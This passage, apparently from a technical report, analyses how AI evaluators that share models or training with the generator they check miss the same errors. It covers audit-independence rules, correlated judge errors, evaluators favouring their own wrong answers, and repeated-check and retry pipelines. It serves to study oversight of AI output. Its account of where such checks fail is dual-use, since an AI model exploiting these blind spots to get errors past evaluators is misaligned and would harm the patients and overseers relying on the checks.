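| Regulator's appointee, different components, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |
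| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% |

The internal team that uses the same model family catches 9.9% of the faults it could in principle see and reports 60% of those, so it discloses 5.9%. It finds none of the faults that require tamper-evident records. Hiring an external firm raises the chance of reporting to 90%, but the firm still discloses only 8.9% for every fault except the rewritten log. An internal team with different components catches 85.9% and reports 60% of those, so it discloses 51.6%.

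In this model, using different components helps far more than using an outside firm. The comparison depends partly on the assumption that the internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, which would be optimistic for a team whose managers punish bad news. But the external firm with the same model family would do better only if the internal team with different components reported fewer than about one in ten of the faults it caught.

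The results are reported to a decimal place but are much less certain than that. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the same-family share of common misses from 80% to 95%, and the internal team's chance of reporting from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also varied the reviewers' basic miss rate from 2% to 30% and moved the four shares of common misses closer together. The overall relationship between grade and performance barely changed, but the exact order of their named arrangements sometimes did. The internal team's worst result of 0% is more reliable because it follows from the evidence threshold alone.

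Two arrangements fail the proposed high-risk minimum of 2 on every scale, yet each scores 51.6% in the worst case, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets it. Both are internal teams with a grade of 3 for components, and their evidence grades are 2 and 3. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which fixed minimums do not allow for, so Ghanem and Al-Bander describe theirs as placeholders.

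This result depends on the assumption that components grade 3 greatly reduces common misses even for faults that no fixed check covers. Without that assumption, both internal teams fall to 30.6%, below the minimum's 45.8%. The result also depends on which faults are included. If invented records are added as a fifth fault, an audit that just meets the high-risk minimum scores zero in the worst case, while the internal team with grade 3 evidence still has some chance of finding every fault.

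The model gives stronger grounds for rejecting averages than for choosing the lowest grade. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated an audit's worst-case assurance, relative to the model, in 92.2% of cases and the lowest grade in 26.6%. Multiplying the three grades overstated it in only 15.6%, but understated it more often. The lowest grade also hides large differences. The regulator's appointee with provider logs and the internal team with attested records both have an overall grade of 1, but their worst results are 0% and 51.6% respectively. The protocol therefore requires an auditor to publish all three grades.

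The model has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score perfectly on catching faults. An evaluator that rejected every answer about medicines would have a false-accept rate of zero for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander want reports to give the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find by their own testing, so the 5.9% is the second AI agent's contribution, not the whole audit team's.

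### What existing rules ask of an independent checker

Professional rules on independence are mostly about people and money. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the international code of ethics for accountants requires auditors to be free of compromising interests and relationships, and treats an auditor as either independent or not. An accountancy firm with no ties to the medicines company could meet that test while marking the answers with the same model that generated them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also report that Britain's Financial Reporting Council found in 2025 that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

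ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. It has a clause on managing impartiality, with a subclause on conflicts of interest. None of its headings concerns models or tools that the certifier shares with its client, and Ghanem and Al-Bander read the standard as not addressing the subject. ISO/IEC classify such certification as a third-party activity, but a certificate for the medicines company's management system would not show that anyone had tested the company's evaluator on its generator's errors.

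New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The definition excludes anyone who

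- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship, during the audit, with the employer or the vendor
- has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either of them, during the audit

An auditor who has used the tool is therefore ineligible, but one who uses the same underlying model in another product is not. A fee for the audit does not seem to count as a financial interest, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says a vendor may have an independent auditor examine its tool. The city does not approve auditors, and the law does not require an employer to act on the audit's results.

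The definition doesn't mention shared models, but this matters less for these audits than it would for the medicines company. A bias audit must compare selection or scoring rates across groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, and an auditor can calculate those rates without a language model. If a regulator copied the definition into a rule about AI evaluators, the rule would leave out the main technical risk.

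The EU's AI Act often requires no outside assessor for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedures for checking these systems before they go on the market. In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, the provider must use internal control, which involves no outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, providers that have fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and an outside assessor, called a notified body. Other providers of biometric systems must use a notified body.

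The EU AI Act's rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Both dates reflect the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from July 27, 2026. The amendment replaced only one paragraph of Article 43, the one on regulated products. Manufacturers of these products follow the assessment procedure in the legislation that covers them, and do not need an outside assessor merely because a product contains a high-risk AI system.

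Where the Act does require a notified body, the European Commission's *Article 31* text sets strict rules on control. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and it may not sell consultancy services that conflict with its independence. Article 31 does not mention shared models, and it even allows a notified body to use high-risk systems it has assessed where its own operations need them.

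Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal control a control grade of 1 and assessment by a notified body a 3. Both grades seem too high. Article 43 does not require a second team for internal control, so a provider whose developers assessed their own work might deserve a 0. For biometric systems, the provider may usually choose any notified body, which is closer to their description of grade 2. The grades also don't cover an arrangement created by the amended Act. For some systems under the EU's AI Office, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission appoints the notified body for any required outside assessment, but the provider pays it directly.

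Britain's September 2026 guidance for public-sector AI recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a team could record this testing and lower its official estimate of the remaining risk even if the testers used the same model family as the system under test.

### Documenting each kind of independence

A practitioner who attests the medicines pipeline could replace the single word "independent" with separate statements, each supported by its own evidence.

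| Kind | What to document | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who runs, pays for, hosts and can instruct each model | Contracts, payment records and conflict-of-interest declarations |
| Model | Origin, version, tuning data, tools, guardrails and hosting of both models | Attested configuration and the developers' signed statements |
| Context | Everything the evaluator received or could open | The complete input, compared with its recorded hash, and a list of permissions |
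| Error | Results on this generator's errors and on comparable errors from other authors | A repeat of part of the test |

Principal independence depends on more than formal ownership. If the medicines company can edit the evaluator's prompt or cancel its cloud account, it can influence the evaluator even when another firm runs it. Whoever assigns the grade also needs to be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the verification company Certisyn gave its own records a control grade of 2, and comment that such a claim has a control grade of 0.

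Context independence depends on what the evaluator could access as well as what the company sent it. In Song's experiment, one reviewer ran through a coding tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song had no record of which directory that was. None of the reviewer's findings mentioned the answer key, but this does not rule out access to it. An early version of Song's paper also mislabelled one arrangement as lacking context independence, and Song corrected the label after comparing it with the experiment's code. An attester should therefore examine the evaluator's inputs and permissions rather than rely on a label such as "fresh session".

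Model independence is harder to document because a hash identifies a model file but doesn't show what the model was derived from. If a developer trains the generator's model a little further and uses the result as the evaluator, enclaves could prove that the two files differ, even though one is a slightly altered copy of the other. Different brand names don't establish independence either, since two companies can build products on the same open model. An outsider needs a signed account of the model's lineage, including the model it started from and the data used to train it. The account should also state whether the developer trained it on another model's outputs, because that can pass on the other model's mistakes.

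Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, an audit scores at most 1 for shared components if either party withholds its model's lineage because, they write, "unknown is not independent". The developer knows where its model came from, but the relying party does not. If withholding the lineage earned full credit, a developer whose evaluator shared an ancestor with the generator would do best to withhold it.

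Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to contest the cap. A developer may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, and its model may really be unrelated to the generator. Under the cap, the model gets no credit for being unrelated if nobody outside the developer has been able to check, but this doesn't imply wrongdoing. The developer could disclose the model's lineage to an auditor in confidence.

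The cap may be too lenient, because an evaluator of unknown origin could be the generator's own model under another name, which deserves a 0. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, a grade 0 evaluator catches 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed, while a grade 1 evaluator catches 29.0%. A cautious relying party could assume grade 0 until it sees evidence for a higher grade. A disclosed lineage is not proof either, since the protocol relies on developers to disclose it truthfully.

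## Whether generator and evaluator make the same mistakes

A relying party can learn from a disclosed lineage which components two models share, but not how often both models fail on the same question. That rate depends on how often each model fails and how strongly their failures are correlated.

### The chance that both fail

Let *a* be the share of questions that the generator answers wrongly, and *b* the share on which the evaluator would accept a wrong answer. The correlation between these failures, ρ, is 0 if neither makes the other more likely. It is the covariance of the two failures divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is Pr(both fail) − *ab*, and the standard deviations are √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Rearranging gives the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to an AI system and its auditor:

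Pr(both fail) = *ab* + ρ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

To check the formula, suppose both models fail at the same rate, *p*. If ρ is 0, the formula gives *p*², the product of the two rates. If ρ is 1, it gives *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*. The evaluator then accepts every mistake the generator makes, so the company gains nothing by running it.

For the medicines company, *a* and *b* are both 10%, so the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

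| Correlation | Wrong answers released per 1,000 drafts | Wrong share of released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.11 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 0.33 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |

A correlation of one third is enough to quadruple the number of wrong answers that reach the public.

Two models can have correlated failures without sharing any particular weakness, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and each model fails on 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each then fails on 100 questions overall. Even if their failures are unrelated within each group, both fail on 18 hard questions and 2 easy ones, so the gate releases 20 wrong answers, twice the 10 predicted by multiplying the two overall failure rates. The evaluator still has error independence, which is judged by comparing mistakes on equally difficult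 questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that reviewers with nothing in common still miss the same hard cases, but they leave this out of their numerical model.

### What a panel of evaluators is worth

The company might respond by adding evaluators and taking a majority vote. If *n* evaluators each fail at rate *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

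The average of *m* independent evaluators would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between evaluators is 0.5, three evaluators are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes and nine to 1.8. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent votes.

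Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. A panel of five was already equivalent to 1.96.

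The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an operator would need the correct answers to know which model was best. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models had voted independently.

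Using models from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.436 between models from the same family and 0.389 between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.603. A panel of the best model from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

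Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the models may share a defensible reading that most people did not choose. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation of the shuffled errors was 0.060, so difficulty of that kind explains little of the 0.391. A different measure of difficulty might explain more, because the sentences that people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that confuse language models. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

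Effective votes measure how far averaging reduces random variation. They do not give the number of wrong drafts that every evaluator on a panel would accept. For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common causes from reliability engineering. If a shared cause makes every evaluator miss an error with probability γ, and each otherwise misses it independently with probability *q*, the chance that all *k* evaluators miss it is

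γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*

Suppose a generator produces 100 wrong drafts, and the company's evaluators all accept the same 30 because they learned the same outdated guidance. Each evaluator also independently accepts one in seven of the other 70, so one evaluator accepts 40 wrong drafts on average. If the company requires two evaluators to accept a draft, an average of 31.4 wrong drafts get through, and if it requires three, 30.2 do. Adding more of these evaluators never brings the average below 30. A single evaluator that had learned the current guidance could catch some of those 30.

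### Choosing the same wrong answer

Some evaluators check a draft by answering the question themselves and comparing the results. Such an evaluator accepts a wrong draft only if it also gets the question wrong and arrives at the same wrong answer. Its false-accept rate on this generator's errors is therefore the product of two conditional probabilities:

Pr(evaluator wrong, given generator wrong) × Pr(same answer, given both wrong)

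In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both err choose the same wrong answer. They tested more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. Song reports that on one leaderboard the wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if both models had picked at random from three wrong options. If the medicines company's evaluator also got half of the generator's failed questions wrong, and matched the generator's answer on 60% of those, it would accept 30 of the 100 wrong drafts.

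Kim and colleagues found that two models agree more if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and also if both are more accurate. A company that upgrades its evaluator may therefore get one that makes fewer mistakes overall, but whose mistakes are more likely to match the generator's.

In a specialised field, the agreement can be even stronger. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

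Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a misconception. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer one wrong option because it is closer to the truth than the others. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of those cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but if the medicines company's pharmacists mark a draft wrong and every model accepts it, someone should check the marking before concluding that the models share a blind spot.

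### Whether evaluators favour their own errors

The studies so far compared models that each did the same task. A more direct test of error independence is to show an evaluator wrong answers from several generators, including itself, and compare how often it accepts them. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models of roughly four to eight billion parameters, which answered questions about medical images. The researchers kept 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a fresh session, without being told which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 judgments, and any that accepted an answer were mistaken.

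Some models accept almost any answer, and some make mistakes that almost every evaluator accepts. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to estimate each evaluator's leniency and how easily each generator's errors were accepted, and then estimated the extra effect when evaluator and generator were the same model. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the model had written it.

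The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If the medicines company's evaluator accepts 40% of comparable errors by other authors, its odds are 40 to 60. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 raises the acceptance rate to about 61%, and multiplying them by 8.53 raises it to 85%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since small models that read medical images may behave differently from large ones that read text.

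The effect could come from self-preference, a general tendency to favour one's own answers whether they are right or wrong. To check, Jin, Zhao and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, after adjustment, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. More than half of the effect on errors could therefore be general self-preference, leaving about 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12) specific to errors. But MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the first test, favoured its own correct answers as much as its own wrong ones.

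Hiding the draft helped little. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that wrote each one answer the question again in a fresh session. The new answer was correct in only 125 cases, and in 1,138 it repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A fresh session cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time it processes the image.

The same model became a better evaluator when it had to look for a specific piece of evidence. In this method, the model compares the draft with a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish them, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. It then looks for that detail with both answers hidden and uses what it finds to choose between them. The average false-accept rate fell from 58.9% with the best competing method to 39.5%, which is still high.

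An evaluator can also favor content from models related to it. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write stories in Chinese with some English mixed in. Two of them, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the stories out of 20 without knowing which model had written each one. Three people also scored 180 of the shorter stories, so the researchers could see which models' stories each evaluator overrated. GPT-5.6-Sol overrated its own stories by 0.45 points and those by two other GPT models by 0.52, relative to stories by other developers' models. The difference between the two figures was not significant. An operator that replaced GPT-5.6-Sol with another GPT model might therefore keep the same bias.

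The DeepSeek evaluator showed no such preference. Neither evaluator showed a clear preference on longer stories, but that test was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on the shorter stories. Half a point did not change the ranking of the twelve models, but it could decide borderline cases at a gate that releases everything above a pass mark.

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic favouritism by evaluators towards models from their own family. Models answered questions about videos and cited the moments that supported each claim. People marked 80 answers by two Gemini models and two Qwen models, and an automated evaluator built from Gemini models ranked the four models in the same order as the people. When Gemini-3-Pro was the evaluator, it gave its own answers 40.0 out of 100 and those of Gemini-2.5-Flash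 44.7.

Gemini-3-Pro's lower score for its own answers is weaker evidence than it appears, because people also scored Gemini-3-Pro lower. Averaged over the study's two sets of videos, people gave Gemini-3-Pro 33.0 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 40.9, a gap of 7.9 points. The gap in Gemini-3-Pro's scores was 4.7 points, which slightly favours its own answers, but with only 20 questions this difference could easily be chance. An evaluator can also rank models correctly while accepting particular false claims that its own model family tends to make, and the ranking would not reveal this.

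### Adding a reviewer from another developer

Song's 900-session experiment tested whether a second model finds errors the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song tried ten review arrangements and ran each one three times on every piece. Claude reviewed its own work in some arrangements, and GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models reviewed it in the others.

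Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from using a different model or a more capable one. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

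For single reviews, the best GPT-5.4 arrangement had an F1 score of 32.3%, and Claude in a fresh session had 28.6%. This difference was not significant either, though that does not prove the two are equally good. Claude scored higher on code (40.7% against 37.2%) and GPT-5.4 on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%), so the better choice may depend on the task, but Song did not test those differences for significance.

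In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65 others. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Some of this correlation probably arises because certain kinds of error are harder to find, since Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the places where the author had left out necessary context.

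The 56.7% is Song's best result from any mixed pairing of the runs, and the lowest was 44.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. The scoring program may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the headline figures were in English.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones because, according to Song's logs, Claude itself inserted them on instruction. A model that can insert a mistake deliberately may well detect the same mistake later. It is less likely to detect a false claim that it generates as true, such as the medicines company's outdated guidance. A second model might therefore be more useful against natural mistakes than Song's results suggest, but the experiment did not test this.

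### When the two rates may be multiplied

The medicines company can multiply the generator's error rate by the evaluator's false-accept rate if it measured the second rate on this generator's errors. Otherwise, it can use the evaluator's weakest category to calculate a ceiling on how many wrong drafts pass. If the evaluator accepts 55% of answers that rely on outdated guidance and a smaller share of every other kind of wrong answer, at most 55 of the 100 wrong drafts should pass, whatever the mix of errors. This ceiling relies on the same assumptions as the contract that gave a false-accept rate for each type of error.

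Software engineers once hoped to multiply failure rates without such tests. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with students at two universities. The students wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other.

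Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, eight or more would be expected to fail together only about once in five billion tests.

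The students had not copied from each other, but they gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one model, or by several with similar training, may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

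Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires, because joint failures would be too rare to count. The medicines company can test for independence more easily because its generator makes a hundred mistakes in every thousand drafts.

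### A checker that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes one special case in which multiplication is valid. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

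Littlewood and Rushby multiply two different kinds of probability. One, *p*_A, is the chance that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The other, *p*_B, is the chance that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that would make it fail on some demand. Their result is

Pr(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The reasoning is as follows.

1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail.
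2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Its design either has a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. If *p*_A is known, a failure of the main system on one demand is no evidence about the backup's design.
4. The chance that the main system fails and the backup is imperfect is therefore exactly *p*_A × *p*_B.
5. An imperfect backup may still work on that particular demand, so the chance that both fail is no higher than this.

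The argument holds for hard cases too, because a fault-free design doesn't fail on any demand. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

The medicines company cannot use this result for its language-model evaluator. That evaluator certainly accepts some wrong answers, so *p*_B is 1 and the ceiling is the generator's error rate. The company could use the result for the small program that checks doses against the pharmacists' table. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 drafts give a wrong dose, and an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the program or table at 5%. The chance that a draft contains a wrong dose and passes is then at most 3% × 5%, or 0.15%.

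There is a 95% chance that no wrong dose will ever pass and a 5% chance that up to 30 will pass in every 1,000 drafts. The difference between this and a steady 1.5 per 1,000 would matter to an insurer.

An assessor also has to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about one may be connected to doubts about the other. Suppose one team configured the generator and wrote the dose program, and the assessor thinks the team is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, both probabilities are 1%. If it is careless, the generator gives a wrong dose in 5% of drafts and the program has a 9% chance of being imperfect. The average probabilities are 3% and 5%, and their product is 0.15%, but averaging the products for the two cases gives 0.23%. Littlewood and Rushby show how to calculate a cautious bound from three estimates when doubts are connected in this way.

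An assessment of the checker must also cover everything the checker depends on. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330, in which software handled faulty sensor readings badly and had no independent backup. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. Faults in a connector that the dose program shares with the generator would therefore count towards *p*_B.

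### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is closer to perfect than almost any other evaluator of a model's work. In a language such as Lean, the author writes a formal statement and a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The generator could write a program that calculates doses, and a proof that for every age and weight, the calculated dose is no higher than the maximum in the pharmacists' table. The kernel would reject a long and persuasive proof if one step were invalid. It is not trained on web pages, so it cannot share the generator's misconceptions about medicine, and people who use it for unrelated proofs might also notice faults in it.

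A proof can have correct steps and still prove the wrong statement. To be confident that a checker is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby want a formal specification, strong grounds for believing that it captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. They warn that detailed requirements are often wrong. The medicines statement might give the maximum daily dose where the pharmacists meant a single dose, or leave out patients with kidney disease. It might also apply only to adults who weigh both more than 50 kg and less than 40 kg. No such adult exists, so every program, even a dangerous one, would satisfy it.

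The gate should therefore confirm that the proof establishes the exact statement the company approved. It should also reject proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions, because proof languages let authors declare a statement true without proving it.

Littlewood and Rushby's argument can apply if pharmacists and engineers agree on one statement before the generator starts. In that case, *p*_B is the chance that the statement or the kernel is faulty. The argument fails if the generator writes a new statement for each program, because a single misreading of the request can produce a wrong program, a wrong statement that matches it and a valid proof connecting the two. If the generator wrote 1,000 programs and misread the request for 100 of them in this way, the kernel would correctly accept the proofs for all 100 wrong programs.

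The company could have another model compare each statement with the original request, but that model might misread the request in the same way. But a statement is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, so a pharmacist may have time to check it with help from someone who reads the formal language.

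## Failures that appear only when the two models run together

In studies of shared mistakes, researchers usually keep both models unchanged, have each one answer or judge a fixed set of items once, and compare the results. In a working pipeline, the gate removes some drafts and may trigger new ones, and the company sometimes replaces or retrains a model. These steps change which errors the evaluator reads and which reach the public, so the pipeline can get worse even while both models still pass their own tests.

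### Errors that survive a check

The wrong answers that get past an evaluator over-represent the kinds of mistake it is worst at catching. The medicines company's evaluator accepts 55% of answers that rely on outdated guidance but only 5% of wrong doses. Outdated guidance accounts for 70% of the generator's mistakes, so on average it accounts for 38.5 of the 40 wrong answers that the gate releases to the public, or 96%, and wrong doses account for the other 1.5.

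Suppose the company adds a second evaluator with the same strengths and weaknesses. Tested on fresh drafts, it also accepts 40% of the wrong ones. But in the pipeline it reads only the drafts the first evaluator accepted, and the wrong ones among these are nearly all outdated guidance. Of every 100 wrong drafts, 40 reach the second evaluator, which accepts about 21 of them, or 53%. Multiplying 40% by 40% would give only 16.

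Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives the general rule for a gate that releases an answer only if all *k* checks accept it. Han assumes that correct answers always pass.

1. If a share *p* of the drafts are right, the odds that a draft is right before any check are *p*/(1 − *p*).
2. Each wrong answer has its own chance, α, of being accepted by any one check. For some errors α is close to 0 and for others it is close to 1.
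3. For a given wrong answer, the checks decide independently, so it passes all *k* with probability α^*k*.
4. The average of α^*k* over all the generator's wrong answers is *m*ₖ, called the *k*-th moment of the false-accept rate.
5. Right answers pass with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability *m*ₖ, so by Bayes' theorem:

odds after *k* acceptances = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *m*ₖ

If α were the same for every error, *m*ₖ would be α^*k*, and every check would improve the odds by the same factor. When α varies, *m*ₖ is larger than the mean of α raised to the power *k* for two or more checks. If the company's evaluator always accepts 30 of the 100 wrong drafts and accepts each of the others one time in seven, the mean is 0.4 and the second moment is 0.3 + 0.7/49 = 0.314, almost twice 0.4² = 0.16.

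In Han's example, half the drafts are right, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column below follows from the example's distribution of α.

| Checks passed | Share right, if checks were independent | Share right, with correlation | Wrong answers accepted by the latest check, among those that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
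| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 86% |

An operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect five of them to give 99.8% reliability. Actual reliability is 95.3%, so about 20 times as many of the released answers are wrong. The checks are identical, but the only errors that reach the fifth are those the first four missed.

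Blind spots put a ceiling on what any number of checks can achieve. If the evaluator accepts a share γ of the generator's errors every time, *m*ₖ can't fall below γ, and the share of released answers that are right can't rise above

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)γ)

If half the drafts are right and 10% of the errors are in a blind spot, the ceiling is 91%. For the medicines company, *p* is 90% and γ is 30%, so the ceiling is 96.8%. At least 3.2% of released answers will be wrong, even if the company runs the evaluator a thousand times on each draft. If the company had multiplied 40% by itself five times, it would have expected only about 0.1% to be wrong.

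Extra checks can also make released answers less accurate, because real evaluators reject some right answers. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of released answers that are right rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. In this example, few right answers are obvious enough to pass every check, while a larger share of the wrong ones are almost undetectable. A long series of checks therefore removes right answers faster than it removes the remaining wrong ones.

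Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the 95.3% was not measured on a real pipeline. The theory also treats all the checks as alike, which suits repeated runs of one model better than a panel of different models. But whenever some errors are easier to miss than others, multiplying the average rate overstates what repeated checks of this kind achieve, provided that correct answers pass.

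The pharmacists' test set could not have exposed this problem because it contains other authors' errors. Testing the evaluator once on each of this generator's wrong drafts would give the correct average acceptance rate of 40%, but that could mean that, out of 100 errors, the evaluator always accepts 40 or accepts each one 40% of the time. Collecting several verdicts on each draft would distinguish these cases, so a better test of the evaluator could have caught the problem if it used this generator's errors.

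### Writing a new draft after a rejection

Resubmitting a rejected draft gives the evaluator another chance to accept the same wrong answer, so the company might forbid it and have the generator write a new draft instead. This works well on easy questions, where the next draft is probably right. But suppose that on hard questions 80% of drafts are wrong, and that the evaluator accepts 40% of the wrong drafts and all the right ones. With one draft per question, 20% of patients who ask a hard question get a right answer, 32% get a wrong one, and 48% get no answer.

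The company regards the 48% as poor service, so it lets the generator try again. The following results assume that each new draft and verdict is an independent draw.

| Drafts allowed | Hard questions answered rightly | Answered wrongly | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 47.4% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 54.7% | 11.1% |
| No limit | 38.5% | 61.5% | 0% |

The last row comes from 0.32/0.52, the share of all accepted drafts that are wrong. That share is 61.5% in every row, so an auditor who looked only at released answers to hard questions would see no change. But nearly twice as many patients now get a wrong answer, because patients who would have received no answer now receive one that is more likely wrong than right.

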